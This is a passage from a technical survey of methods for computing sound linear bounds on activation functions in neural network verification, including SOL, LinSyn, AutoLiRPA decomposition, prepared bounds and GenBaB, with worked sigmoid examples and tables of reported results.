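When the interval contains zero, any change in slope lowers the line on one side of zero. The rule is to round the slope in the direction that lowers the line on the shorter side, then raise the intercept enough to compensate at that end. On [−2, 4] with three decimals, the slope becomes 0.191 and the intercept becomes 0.54087 + 0.001 × 2, rounded up to 0.543. The line 0.191x + 0.543 is sound, and its height at the midpoint is 0.734 instead of 0.7313. In double precision, the increase is negligible.

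Safe coefficients also require safe values of f. Hongthong and Kearfott advise against trusting a library's exponential or power function unless its accuracy is known, and use interval arithmetic instead. For odd powers such as x³, the best line may run from one end of the graph to a point of tangency, as it does for the sigmoid. They approximate that point with Newton's method, then use an interval version of the method to enclose the true point in a small range. The final line passes through the corner of the resulting box that keeps it on the safe side of the curve.

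The papers on the three verifiers describe nothing comparable for their main lines. Ryou and colleagues mention floating-point error only in speech preprocessing, where a logarithm follows a square. A slightly negative lower bound on the square would make the logarithm undefined, so they use a threshold of 10⁻⁵ to keep the bound positive. For the LSTM products, Prover's exact shift leaves the plane touching the surface, so a rounding error could make the plane unsound.

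The margins that DeepG and LinSyn add for other reasons also give some protection against rounding error. DeepG's tolerance is usually much larger than any rounding error, but its proof allows the true violation to be as large as the tolerance, leaving no room for rounding error. LinSyn's margin is more dependable, because dReal accepts a line only if it is more than 10⁻⁷ above the function everywhere. That covers double-precision errors for coefficients of ordinary size, but it might not cover single-precision errors, since one rounding can change a number near 1 by about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

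Even with safe lines, the calculations that follow can introduce errors. Backsubstitution rounds at every multiplication and addition, and a solver for the large linear program returns only an approximate optimum. For the linear program, Hongthong and Kearfott cite work by Neumaier and Shcherbina and by Jansson, who showed how to compute a rigorous bound from an approximate dual solution. That bound is rigorous for the network only if the lines stored in the program are sound.

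## Sampling adaptively to reach a chosen accuracy

Shifting a sampled line makes it a valid bound but cannot correct a poor slope. Taking more samples can correct the slope. Balunović et al. and Ryou et al. both proved that their lines approach the optimum as the number of samples grows, but these results don't give the number of samples that a particular function needs.

Biktairov and Deshmukh designed SOL (Sampling-based Optimal Linear bounding) to return a sound line whose gap area is at most ε above the minimum, for any ε > 0 the user chooses in advance. They present it as the only known method that efficiently comes arbitrarily close to the optimum for Lipschitz functions in general. The two earlier convergence theorems, which they do not cite, weaken that claim a little. SOL's real advance is that it stops after finitely many steps with a proven limit on its distance from the optimum.

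### The loop

By the midpoint identity, an excess area of ε corresponds to an excess height of η = ε/(u − l) at the midpoint c. SOL works as follows.

1. Cut [l, u] into a few equal cells.
2. Solve the sampled linear program with the centres of the cells as the sample points. Call the resulting line g.
3. For each cell, compute a required gap Δ. If g is at least Δ above f at the cell's centre, it is at or above f throughout the cell.
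4. Halve every cell whose actual gap is more than η short of Δ, and go back to step 2.
5. When there are no such cells left, raise the line by η and return it.

DeepG also splits the interval where a violation may be large, but only to find the shift for a line it has already chosen. SOL adds the new centres to the linear program, so each split can improve the slope too.

### How large the gap must be

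Let a be the slope of g. For a cell with centre p and half-width δ, SOL computes the required gap in two ways and uses the smaller value.

The first needs only a Lipschitz constant L for f. Between p and any other point x in the cell, the line falls by at most |a|δ and f rises by at most Lδ, so

g(x) − f(x) ≥ g(p) − f(p) − (|a| + L)δ.

The slope a cannot exceed L in size. An optimal line for the samples normally passes through one sample on each side of c, so its slope is the average slope of f between those two points. The required gap is therefore at most

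Δ = 2Lδ.

With several inputs, the slope is at most GL, where G depends on the shape of the region and the arrangement of the samples. The required gap is then (1 + G)Lδ, where δ is the distance from the cell's centre to its corners.

The second way also uses the derivative. Suppose f′ has Lipschitz constant L₂, which for a twice-differentiable function means that f″ is never larger than L₂ in size. Within the cell, f then stays within L₂δ²/2 of its tangent at p. The distance between that tangent and the line g changes at the rate |f′(p) − a|, so it shrinks by at most |f′(p) − a|δ. Adding the two amounts gives

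Δ = |f′(p) − a|δ + L₂δ²/2.

This second formula matters most near a point where the best line touches the curve without crossing it. The gap is close to zero there, so SOL can stop splitting only when Δ is at most about η. The line and the curve also have the same slope there, so only the term L₂δ²/2 remains. For the sigmoid, L is 1/4 and L₂ is about 0.0962. With δ = 0.01, the first formula requires a gap of 0.005, while the second requires only about 0.000005 at the point of contact.

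The user has to supply these constants, and underestimating either one can make the final line unsound. For GELU, L = 1.13 and L₂ = 0.80 are valid for all real inputs.

### The sigmoid in three rounds

We return to the sigmoid on [−2, 4] with ε = 0.06, which gives η = 0.01. We start with four cells of width 1.5, centred at −1.25, 0.25, 1.75 and 3.25. The sampled program gives the line through the two middle samples, 0.1932x + 0.5139. The second formula gives the smaller required gap in every cell.

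| Cell | Gap at the centre | Required gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, −0.5] | 0.050 | 0.042 | keep |
| [−0.5, 1] | 0 | 0.067 | split |
| [1, 2.5] | 0 | 0.077 | split |
| [2.5, 4] | 0.179 | 0.145 | keep |

The outer cells are already safe, because the line is far above the curve there. SOL halves the two inner cells and solves the program again with six samples. The next two rounds repeat this process.

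| Round | Cells | Slope | Height at the midpoint | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1932 | 0.7071 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.1958 | 0.7248 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.1964 | 0.7295 | 0.005 |

After the third round, no cell is more than 0.01 short, so SOL raises the line by 0.01 and returns 0.1964x + 0.5431. At the midpoint this line is 0.7395 high, compared with the optimum of 0.7311. Its gap area is 0.050 above the minimum, which is within the chosen 0.06. For the network with output y = s(z) − 0.2z, the line gives y ≤ 0.550.

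### Why the result is within ε of the optimum

The first of the guarantee's two parts is soundness. When the loop ends, the gap between the line and f at the centre of every cell is at least Δ − η. Raising the line by η makes each of these gaps at least Δ, so the raised line is at or above f throughout each cell. Since the cells cover the whole interval, the raised line is an upper bound on f over all of it.

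The second part compares heights at the midpoint. The lowest height any sound line can have there is F(c), the height of the concave envelope, and the sampled optimum g(c) is never above it. The raised line is sound, so F(c) ≤ g(c) + η. Together,

g(c) ≤ F(c) ≤ g(c) + η.

The raised line is therefore at most η higher than the optimal line at the midpoint, so its gap area exceeds the minimum by at most η(u − l) = ε.

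This argument assumes an exact solution to the sampled program, but SOL's bisection solver stops within some tolerance τ of the sampled optimum. This adds at most τ(u − l) to the excess area.

Since ε is an absolute area, the shift η = ε/(u − l) grows as the interval narrows. With ε = 10⁻³ and an interval of width 0.01, the shift is 0.1. The sigmoid changes by at most 0.0025 over such an interval, so even a constant line would be far tighter. The guarantee still holds, but an area error of 10⁻³ is much larger than the area between the sigmoid and a good line on that interval.

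A verifier can avoid this by raising the line only by the largest remaining shortfall. Biktairov and Deshmukh also show that this is enough, but their printed algorithm adds the full η. On the interval of width 0.01, two cells are enough to bring the smaller shift below 10⁻⁶. In the sigmoid example above, the smaller shift is 0.005 instead of 0.01.

### How many cells SOL needs

A uniform version of SOL would skip the loop and use equal cells small enough that 2Lδ ≤ η. No cell can then fall short by more than η, because the gap at each centre is never negative. The adaptive version needs far fewer cells. The table continues the sigmoid example to smaller values of ε, starting each time from the same four cells.

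| ε | Rounds | Cells at the end | Cells processed over all rounds | Cells in the uniform version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3 | 8 | 18 | 150 |
| 10⁻³ | 6 | 14 | 54 | 9,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9 | 20 | 108 | 900,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 13 | 28 | 208 | 90,000,000 |

Each round splits only the two cells next to the midpoint, where the best line touches the curve. The other cells can stay large. Let t be the distance from the point of contact and k the size of f″ there. The gap grows like kt²/2 and the slope difference like kt. By the second formula, the gap must therefore be at least about ktδ + L₂δ²/2, which is less than kt²/2 if δ is a small enough fraction of t. Cells can therefore grow in proportion to their distance from the point of contact, so the number of cells grows only like log(1/ε).

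With the first formula alone, δ would have to be less than about kt²/(4L), a much smaller width when t is small. The number of cells would then grow like 1/√ε. Reaching ε = 10⁻⁵ in this example would take a few thousand cells.

The best line may instead pass through an end of the graph, as on [−2, 2]. No cell centre lies exactly at an end, so SOL has to halve the outermost cell until its centre is very close. Starting from cells of width 1 with ε = 10⁻⁵, this takes 15 halvings at the left end. Each halving adds only one cell there, so the number of cells still grows logarithmically as ε shrinks. Adding the two ends to the sampled program would reduce the number of halvings to five without affecting the guarantee.

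The proven worst case is much less favourable. With d inputs, SOL splits a cell into 2^d smaller ones, and it never splits a cell whose size is below a fixed multiple of ε, so there are at most about ε^(−d) cells. Each round adds at least one cell and takes time proportional to the number of cells. Biktairov and Deshmukh therefore bound the total time by O(ε^(−2d)), which is O(ε^(−2)) for a single input.

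A linear function is one of the hard cases for SOL. Its best upper bound is the function itself, so there is no gap between the two in any cell. With the first formula, SOL has to split every cell until 2Lδ ≤ η, which takes about ε^(−d) cells. With the second, the slope difference is zero, so SOL can stop when L₂δ²/2 ≤ η, after about ε^(−d/2) cells.

If the function is known to be straight, L₂ can be set to zero and sampling can stop at once. SOL uses more cells than it needs when L₂ is too large for the interval, which can also happen with real activation functions. For example, GELU is almost exactly the line y = x on [5, 7], but with ε = 10⁻⁵ and L₂ = 0.80, SOL needs about 500 cells there. The second derivative of GELU never exceeds 0.000035 in size on that interval, and with this value for L₂, two cells are enough. Computing L₂ separately for each interval can therefore save a lot of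 work, as long as the computation never underestimates it.

### Speed and accuracy on single functions

Biktairov and Deshmukh measured SOL on 1,000 bounding problems for each of GELU, Swish and LogLog, with the ends of each interval drawn uniformly from [−3, 3]. The average running time grew roughly like log²(1/ε). The sigmoid example may explain this growth, because the number of rounds and the number of cells in the last round both grow like log(1/ε) there, so the total number of cells processed grows like log²(1/ε).

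These problems all had one input. Biktairov and Deshmukh expect the running time to grow as a power of log(1/ε) with more inputs too, provided that the linear bound touches the function at only a few points and the splits find those points quickly. Their experiments did not test this, and their bisection solver works only for functions of one input.

They also ran LinSyn on the same problems. LinSyn has no accuracy setting, so they compared its one result with SOL's results for a range of ε. For every ε from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, SOL was faster and closer to the optimum on average. At ε = 10⁻⁵ it took a third of LinSyn's time, and its lines were about 10 times tighter.

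The factor of 10 compares excess areas over the optimum, not whole gap areas. To estimate the optimum, Biktairov and Deshmukh took SOL's line at its most accurate setting for each problem and lowered it until its height at the midpoint was just below the best possible. SOL guarantees an excess area of at most 10⁻⁵ at this setting, so LinSyn's average excess was probably no more than about 10⁻⁴. For comparison, the optimal upper lines for the sigmoid on [−2, 2] and [−2, 4] have gap areas of 0.109 and 0.495. LinSyn's lines were therefore very close to optimal, although LinSyn does not guarantee this.

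### Results on six image classifiers

The second experiment tested whether the extra accuracy helps certify networks. Biktairov and Deshmukh built SOL into AutoLiRPA and followed Paulsen and Wang's test procedure for LinSyn, again with 100 random test images per network. They tested three convolutional networks on handwritten digits and three on small colour images. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 in the digits and 1/255 in the colour images.

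The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each method certified, and its running time in seconds.

| Network | AutoLiRPA | LinSyn | SOL, ε = 10⁻³ | SOL, ε = 10⁻⁵ | SOL, ε = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, GELU | 1%, 230 s | 72%, 430 s | 73%, 100 s | 73%, 140 s | 73%, 310 s |
| Digits, LogLog | 0%, 23 s | 23%, 450 s | 23%, 96 s | 24%, 140 s | 24%, 300 s |
| Digits, Swish | 34%, 9 s | 76%, 410 s | 76%, 100 s | 76%, 130 s | 76%, 290 s |
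| Colour images, GELU | 0%, 700 s | 31%, 580 s | 31%, 150 s | 31%, 190 s | 31%, 400 s |
| Colour images, LogLog | 59%, 50 s | 69%, 360 s | 69%, 87 s | 69%, 95 s | 69%, 160 s |
| Colour images, Swish | 3%, 35 s | 35%, 550 s | 37%, 150 s | 37%, 170 s | 37%, 340 s |

SOL certified at least as many images as LinSyn on every network, but its largest lead was two percentage points, which is one or two images with at most 100 images per network. Its advantage in speed was much clearer. With ε = 10⁻³, SOL was between 3.7 and 4.7 times as fast as LinSyn on every network. AutoLiRPA's standard bounds were faster still on four of the six networks, but they certified far fewer images on three of those four.

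Biktairov and Deshmukh also tried changes of up to 2/255 and 4/255 on the colour images. The overall pattern was similar, but all the methods certified too few images for a detailed comparison.

Reducing ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ raised the share of certified images by at most one percentage point, while the running time roughly doubled or tripled. That share is a coarse measure, because a tighter bound changes it only if some image was close to the threshold. But the bounds on the networks' outputs, which would reflect any small improvement, also changed by less than 1%. By comparison, replacing AutoLiRPA's standard bounds with either LinSyn or SOL made the output bounds two to five times tighter.

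There was little left to gain because an excess of 10⁻³ is less than 1% of the minimum gap area for the sigmoid on [−2, 2], and about 0.2% on [−2, 4]. The remaining gap exists because the function is curved and the bound is a straight line, so no choice of ε can remove it. The lack of improvement also suggests that the excessive shift on narrow intervals did little harm in these networks, or that the implementation used the smaller shift.

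For networks like these, a setting of about 10⁻³ is therefore accurate enough, and a verifier can make better use of the remaining time elsewhere. On the colour-image network with GELU, SOL still failed to certify 69% of the correctly classified images. Some of those images may not be robust. To certify more of the rest, the verifier would have to split the neurons' intervals, use more than one line on each side, or choose the slopes by their effect on the network's output instead of by the gap area.

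## Bounds built from simpler operations or prepared in advance

LinSyn and SOL solve linear programs for every neuron while the verifier is running. There are two main ways to avoid this. A verifier can build the bounding line for a complicated function from known bounds on simpler operations, which often makes the line looser. Or a tool can do the slow calculations once, before verification starts, but the results then cover only the cases it calculated.

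### Swish as a product

AutoLiRPA builds bounds from simpler operations. It has no ready-made bounding lines for Swish, x·s(x), so it combines bounding lines for the sigmoid s with bounding planes for a product of two variables. Paulsen and Wang give the resulting bounds on [−1.5, 5.5]. The following calculation reproduces their numbers, with z standing for s(x).

1. Bound the sigmoid by two lines, 0.11x + 0.35 ≤ z ≤ 0.22x + 0.51.
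2. Bound the product using only the ranges of its factors. Here x is at least −1.5 and z is between about 0.18 and 0.99. So (x + 1.5)(z − 0.18) ≥ 0, which rearranges to xz ≥ 0.18x − 1.5z + 0.27. In the same way, (x + 1.5)(0.99 − z) ≥ 0 gives xz ≤ 0.99x − 1.5z + 1.485.
3. Replace z by its lines. Its coefficient is negative in both bounds, so the lower bound needs the sigmoid's upper line and the upper bound needs the lower line. The results are −0.15x − 0.495 and 0.825x + 0.96.

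The table compares these lines with the area-optimal ones at the midpoint, 2, where Swish is 1.762.

| Line | Decomposition | Height at 2 | Area-optimal | Height at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.825x + 0.96 | 2.610 | 0.822x + 0.959 | 2.602 |
| Lower | −0.15x − 0.495 | −0.795 | 1.063x − 0.370 | 1.756 |

The small difference between the upper lines comes from rounding. The product's upper bound is exact at both ends of the interval, and so is the sigmoid's lower line, which is its chord. With exact coefficients, decomposition therefore gives the chord of Swish, which is the optimal upper line. (Rounding also puts both printed lines about 0.004 on the wrong side of the curve at −1.5. A verifier would keep more digits.)

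The lower line is very loose. Even a horizontal line just below Swish's minimum of about −0.278 would be half a unit higher at the midpoint. The area between the two lines is 23.8 with decomposition and 5.9 with the optimal pair.

### Where the tightness goes

Paulsen and Wang explain that replacing the sigmoid with lines partly loses the information that both factors depend on the same x. The product rule then discards most of what remains, because it uses only the two factors' ranges. Its bounds must hold for every pair (x, z) in a rectangle, including x = 5.5 with z = 0.18, although s(5.5) is 0.996. Even with the exact value z = s(2) ≈ 0.881, the product's lower bound at the midpoint, x = 2, is only −0.68. So the product rule causes about 2.4 of the 2.55 lost there, and the sigmoid's upper line causes the other 0.11.

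The inequality (5.5 − x)(0.996 − z) ≥ 0, from the opposite corner of the rectangle, gives another lower plane for the product. This plane leads to the line 1.635x − 3.516, whose height at the midpoint is −0.245. That is better, but still 2.0 below the optimum, and no mixture of the two planes improves on it. All the mixtures have the same height at the centre of the rectangle, where z is 0.589. The sigmoid's best lower line passes through that point, so a mixture with a positive coefficient on z also gives −0.245 at the midpoint. A negative coefficient requires the sigmoid's upper line, which is higher there, so the bound is worse.

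Decomposition loses little when the factors are independent, as in a standard LSTM, as the comparison with LinSyn showed. On the film-review LSTM, Paulsen and Wang found that AutoLiRPA certified as many inputs as the specialised verifier POPQORN and took 37 seconds instead of 1,517. GELU's usual approximate formula contains x three times, once more than Swish's, which may be why decomposition did even worse on the GELU networks.

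The choice between the two planes matters in transformers because they contain very many products of different quantities. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses the fact that taking the higher of two lower planes P and Q at each point gives a tighter bound than either alone. This bound equals P + max(0, Q − P). The max term is a ReLU, so existing methods for bounding ReLUs apply. Bounding it below by a line of slope α gives P + α(Q − P), the same kind of mixture that Shi and colleagues adjust by slope optimisation.

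If a verifier has only the ranges of the two factors, Q − P ranges over an interval that is symmetric about zero. This is the ReLU tie described earlier, where every α gives the same area. One version of the method by Liu and colleagues chooses a plane from the ReLU's input range, and the other searches for a good α with a gradient-based optimiser. They tested 10 transformer models on 140 tasks each and report tighter results on most tasks than a method with one fixed plane, though their method takes longer.

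### Learning the lines in advance

In *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification*, Paulsen and Wang (2022) moved the linear programs offline. For a given activation function, their tool produces a formula that takes l and u and returns a sound line almost immediately. The tool builds the formula for upper lines in four steps.

1. **Divide up the intervals.** Treat each interval [l, u] as a point in a plane and cut the plane into small squares. In the experiments, l and u range from −10 to 10 and each square has side 0.25.
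2. **Choose a form for each square.** Draw sample intervals from the square and look for points where the chord is below the function. If the search finds none for more than half of the intervals, use the chord throughout the square. Otherwise, use a tangent.
3. **Learn the tangent point.** For many intervals in a tangent square, solve the sampled linear program and find the point t where f has the resulting slope. Discard the example if the tangent's intercept differs by more than 0.01 from the program's. Then fit a formula that predicts t from l and u, either a linear one or a small neural network with 50 hidden neurons, whichever has the smaller error.
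4. **Prove a correction.** Use IbexOpt, an optimiser based on interval arithmetic, to find a proven upper limit on the violation over every interval in the square and every x in that interval. Add this limit to the intercept.

If f is differentiable, restricting the lines to chords and tangents excludes no optimal line. An optimal line touches f at the midpoint of the interval or on both sides of it. A sound line that touches f inside the interval is the tangent there, and a line that touches f only at the two ends is the chord.

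Paulsen and Wang predict t instead of the slope and intercept because t is usually close to a linear function of l and u, while the slope is not. The rules for S-shaped functions suggest why, since t is exactly (l + u)/2 when the midpoint tangent is optimal and depends only on l when the best line passes through the left end of the graph.

The correction loosens the bounds because one shift has to cover every interval in a square. For example, suppose the function is the sigmoid, l is between −2 and −1.75, u is between 3.75 and 4, and the learned rule is to use the tangent at the midpoint. On [−2, 4] this tangent is already sound. On [−2, 3.75] the midpoint is 0.875, which is to the left of 0.917, the point whose tangent meets the sigmoid at −2, so the midpoint tangent is 0.0104 too low at the left end. All the lines in the square must therefore rise by at least 0.0104. On [−2, 4] this increases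 the gap area from 0.495 to 0.558, although that line needed no correction. Smaller squares reduce this looseness but require more training and more proofs.

At run time, the verifier finds the right square by rounding l down and u up to multiples of 0.25, so lookup time doesn't depend on the number of squares. The proofs take on the order of an hour, but only once per activation function. They cover only intervals at least 0.01 wide, because the chord's slope involves division by u − l. Outside the range from −10 to 10, the experiments use interval arithmetic, which gives constant bounds. Wide intervals are most likely to need this fallback, and constant bounds are loosest on them.

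The experiments used networks for digit and colour images, with Swish, GELU, Mish and two less common functions. Paulsen and Wang report that the prepared lines verified many more problems than AutoLiRPA's. They caution against comparing running times, because AutoLiRPA is highly engineered for parallel computation and their tool is not. Since AutoLiRPA decomposes each function into simpler operations, the results don't show how much precision the prepared lines lose compared with solving a linear program for each neuron.

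### Two numbers for the whole network

König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, also avoid solving a separate linear program for each neuron, but they search during verification instead of beforehand. Their method chooses two numbers for the whole network, a starting point and a multiplier. To find an upper line for a neuron, it tries the tangent at the starting point. If that line is not a valid upper bound, the method multiplies the tangent point by the multiplier and tries again.

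For the sigmoid on [−2, 4], a starting point of 0.5 and a multiplier of 1.5 give the points 0.5, 0.75 and 1.125. The tangent at 1.125 is the first sound one, and its gap area is 0.4995, close to the minimum of 0.4951. With a multiplier of 3, the first sound tangent is at 1.5, and its gap area is 0.567.

The search maximises the proven lower bound on the network's margin (the score of the correct class minus that of a wrong one) rather than minimising the gap area. SMAC, a general tool for tuning algorithm settings, runs the verifier with different pairs of numbers, using the results so far to choose the next pair. It runs a separate search of 150 trials for each image.

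König and colleagues tested four networks with four perturbation sizes each and report that the average lower bound improved by a mean of 25% across the 16 settings. One setting, on a convolutional sigmoid network for colour images, has a large effect on this figure. Its average bound rose from −15.6 to −5.5, which they count as a 184% improvement. The median improvement is 12%. They calculate these percentages by dividing each gain by the new bound. Relative to the old bounds, the average improvement is about 15%.

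Of 1,600 combinations of image and perturbation size, the number certified rose only from 252 to 260. Many of the average bounds were far below zero, so even a large improvement left them negative. The most useful gains were on images whose bounds were already close to zero. On the same colour-image network with a perturbation a quarter as large, the average bound improved by only 1%, but the method certified two more images.

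König and colleagues also found that their tangent points cluster much more closely around one value than the default points do. This may be partly because the search starts at the same point for every neuron. If an interval is entirely to the right of zero, the tangent to the sigmoid at any positive point is a sound upper line, so the search can stop at its starting point.

### Splitting the interval at a prepared point

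The points at which to split an interval can also be chosen in advance. GenBaB, the branch-and-bound system that Shi and colleagues built into α,β-CROWN, does this for general nonlinear functions. Zero is the obvious place to split a ReLU, because the function is a straight line on either side, but a smooth function has no such point, and the simplest choice, the middle of the interval, may be a poor one.

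GenBaB measures a split by the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two parts. The table gives this area for the sigmoid on [−2, 4], using the area-optimal lines on each part.

| Split point | Total area between the lines |
|---|---|
| No split | 1.11 |
| 0, where the curvature changes | 0.64 |
| 1, the middle | 0.35 |
| 1.7 | 0.25 |

The best split point is near 1.7, where the area is 28% smaller than with a split in the middle. Splitting where the curvature changes is worse than either, because it leaves a long, strongly curved piece from 0 to 4.

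Before verification, GenBaB finds the best split point for each interval in a grid of possible intervals and stores the results in a table. If an input feeds several nonlinear functions, as in an LSTM, GenBaB adds up their areas. During verification, it looks up the closest interval in the table, and splits in the middle if the table gives no valid point. Unlike prepared lines, prepared split points need no proof of soundness, because any point inside the interval is a valid split point and a poor choice only makes the bounds looser. Preparing the table, which is done once per network, took between 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 13 minutes for an LSTM.

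GenBaB must also choose which neuron to split. Computing the new output bound for every candidate would take too long, so it uses a shortcut. A split directly changes only the lines of the functions that take the neuron's value as input, so GenBaB updates those lines to get a new expression in terms of that neuron. It then substitutes the linear bounds it stored for the neuron during the first pass, which are in terms of the network's inputs, and evaluates the result over the input box. An older rule for ReLU networks stops earlier and ignores some of the linear terms.

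Shi and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 12 colour-image networks. They first removed images that basic CROWN could verify or for which an attack found a counterexample, leaving 100 images per network. The table totals their results by activation function.

| Method | Sigmoid (of 400) | Tanh (of 200) | Sine (of 300) | GELU (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without splitting | 126 | 31 | 10 | 104 |
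| Older rule, split in the middle | 138 | 42 | 24 | 157 |
| New rule, split in the middle | 193 | 58 | 111 | 169 |
| New rule, prepared split points | 196 | 59 | 117 | 186 |

Choosing the neuron well mattered much more than choosing the split point well. The new rule for choosing neurons led to 170 more verified images in total, and the prepared split points added another 27, 17 of them on GELU networks. For the sigmoid and tanh, splitting in the middle was almost as good as using the prepared points, so a large reduction in area on one interval, as in the example above, need not lead to many more proofs.

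On four vision transformers, which contain ReLUs, products, divisions and exponentials, GenBaB verified 22 images without splitting, 235 when it split only the ReLUs, and 242 when it could also split the other functions. The ability to split other functions therefore added only seven images. A benchmark on the operation of electric power plants combines a neural network with the equations of the power grid, which include sines and products. An attack found a counterexample for one of its 23 problems, and GenBaB verified the other 22. It verified 16 without splitting and 21 when it split only the ReLUs with the same rule for choosing neurons.

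## Whether the tightest line for a neuron is the best for the network

Most of the methods covered so far choose each neuron's line by its gap area and ignore the rest of the network. The search by König and colleagues was an exception because it tuned its tangent points to raise the proven margin. To compare the two aims, we need to trace how the slack in each line affects the network's output.

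### From gap area to output bound

When backsubstitution replaces a neuron's output with a line, the bound rises by the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient times the vertical gap between the line and the curve. For any input, the final expression is therefore too high by the sum of these products over all the neurons. If a neuron's pre-activation takes every value in its interval equally often, its average gap is the area between the line and the curve divided by the interval's width, so the area-optimal line raises the bound least on average.

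But the verifier reports the largest value of the final expression over the box, not its average. Only the slack at the input where the expression peaks affects that value, and a line that is close to the curve on average can be far from it at that input.

Replacing 0.2 with 0.1 in the earlier worked example gives y = s(z) − 0.1z with z in [−2, 4]. The area-optimal line is still 0.1966z + 0.5345, and it gives y ≤ 0.0966z + 0.5345, which reaches 0.921 at z = 4. The tightest line of slope 0.1 is 0.1z + 0.681. Its z term cancels, leaving y ≤ 0.681, the exact maximum of y.

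| Slope of the upper line | Gap area | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1966 (area-optimal) | 0.495 | 0.921 |
| 0.15 | 0.564 | 0.793 |
| 0.1 | 0.795 | 0.681 |
| 0.05 | 1.226 | 0.903 |

The line with the best bound has 60% more gap area than the area-optimal one. For y = s(z) − kz, the tightest line of slope k gives the bound b(k), which is the maximum of s(z) − kz, so the bound is always exact. In the original example k was 0.2, and the area-optimal line did well only because its slope happened to be close to k. Both examples have the same function and interval but different best slopes, so no measure that depends only on f, l and u could choose the right line in both.

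Minimizing gap area still has a practical advantage, because it requires no information about the rest of the network. A verifier can compute the line as soon as it has the neuron's input interval, then reuse it for every later neuron and every property. The area-optimal line is also a natural starting point for a search that takes the rest of the network into account.

### Two neurons that need different rules

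Zhang and colleagues give an example without a skip connection. Their network has two inputs between −1 and 1 and one hidden layer, and the output ranges they print are those of

y = 7s(x₁ + x₂) − s(x₁ − x₂).

The aim is to prove that y is positive. Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2]. The table compares lower bounds on y from three choices of lines.

| Lines | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| Area-optimal lines for both neurons | −0.079 |
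| Tangents at the ends of the interval for both neurons | 0.164 |
| Lines chosen for their effect on y | 0.307 |
| True minimum of y | 0.334 |

(The paper gives 0.177 for the second row, because it rounds the coefficients of the tangents.)

The area-optimal lines fail to prove the property, even though they are much tighter than the tangents at the ends. They fail because the bound is lowest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where the first pre-activation is −2, the left end of its interval, and the second is 0, the midpoint.

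The first neuron's lower line should be high at −2. The tangent at −2 touches the curve there, while the area-optimal line is 0.055 below it, a loss of 0.38 after multiplying by the coefficient of 7. The second neuron's upper line should be low at the midpoint, as the area-optimal line is. Its height there is 0.527, compared with 0.671 for the tangent at the right end. The best combination uses a different rule for each neuron and gives 7 × 0.1192 − 0.5273 = 0.307.

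Zhang and colleagues found these lines by gradient descent on the tangent points. With one hidden layer, the pre-activation intervals are computed directly from the input box, so changing a line doesn't affect them, and the search problem is convex. In deeper networks, earlier lines determine later intervals, and the problem is no longer convex.

They also compared published rules on 20 sigmoid networks. For each image, they measured the certified radius, the largest change per pixel for which the verifier can prove the classification stays the same. VeriNet, which minimises area, had the largest average radius on 13 networks. DeepCert, which on some intervals uses a tangent parallel to the lower line, had the largest on the other seven. The choice between these two rules made little difference, since their averages were never more than about 3% apart.

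### When a rule for single neurons is enough

Zhang and colleagues define two kinds of tightness. A set of lines is network-wise tightest if no other set gives a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound on any output. An upper line is neuron-wise tightest if it has the smallest gap area of all upper lines that meet the curve at the right end, u. The same definition applies to lower lines, except that they must meet the curve at the left end, l.

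This second definition does not describe the area-optimal lines of the earlier sections. For the sigmoid on [−2, 4], it gives the tangent at the right endpoint, whose gap area of 1.683 is more than three times the minimum.

Their main theorem states that neuron-wise tightest lines are also network-wise tightest under two conditions:

- each input has either only positive or only negative weights to the first hidden layer;
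- all weights in later layers are zero or positive.

Under these conditions, changing one input moves every neuron in the same direction, so all pre-activations reach their upper limits at the same corner of the input box. An upper line that is exact at u adds no error at that corner, and a lower line that is exact at the lower limit adds none at the opposite corner.

This argument does not use the least-area requirement. A horizontal line at height f(u) would give the same output range, and so would interval arithmetic. The theorem also applies to each output separately. The margin between two classes subtracts one output from another, so it can have weights of both signs even when the network has no negative weights.

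In experiments on 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, these lines gave a larger average radius than VeriNet's on every network, by 2.6% to 61%. The paper's headline improvement of 251.28% comes from a table of standard deviations of the radius, not average radii. Restricting the weights also reduces accuracy, and such networks classified only about 40% of the small colour images correctly.

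On networks with weights of both signs, the new lines beat VeriNet's on all 11 convolutional networks, by 0.6% to 35%, but did worse on all nine fully connected ones, by 7% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are more likely to be monotonic, because neurons in the same layer share weights.

Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) propose a different compromise in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*. They call lines of least area "neuron-wise tightest" and claim that these lines stay tightest through one layer. That is true of the average gap, but the example with one hidden layer shows that it is not true of the output bound.

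For S-shaped functions, Xiao and colleagues choose lines that are as close as possible to the curve at the neuron's pre-activation for the unperturbed image, instead of at the midpoint. By the envelope criterion, each line must meet the envelope at that value. If the input box is centred on the image, this pre-activation is the midpoint in the first hidden layer, so the rule changes the lines only in later layers. They report larger certified radii than both VeriNet and DeepCert in 96.67% of their tests. Like minimizing gap area, this rule does not use the weights, but it does use the pre-activation for the unperturbed image.

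### Choosing lines by their effect on the output

The alternative is to minimise the output bound itself. Ryou and colleagues did this in Prover, their verifier for LSTMs. In the single-cell example from the section on shifting, planes with the smallest gap gave only h₂ − h₁ ≥ −0.11, but the proof needs a positive lower bound.

Prover therefore computes several sound planes for the same product, using samples from different parts of its region, and takes a weighted average of them. The average is sound if the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The output bound depends on the weights, which gradient descent adjusts separately for each input to be certified. With the adjusted weights, Prover proves the property in the example. According to Ryou and colleagues, earlier work on ReLU networks showed that always minimising the gap can be less precise than adapting the bounds to the property.

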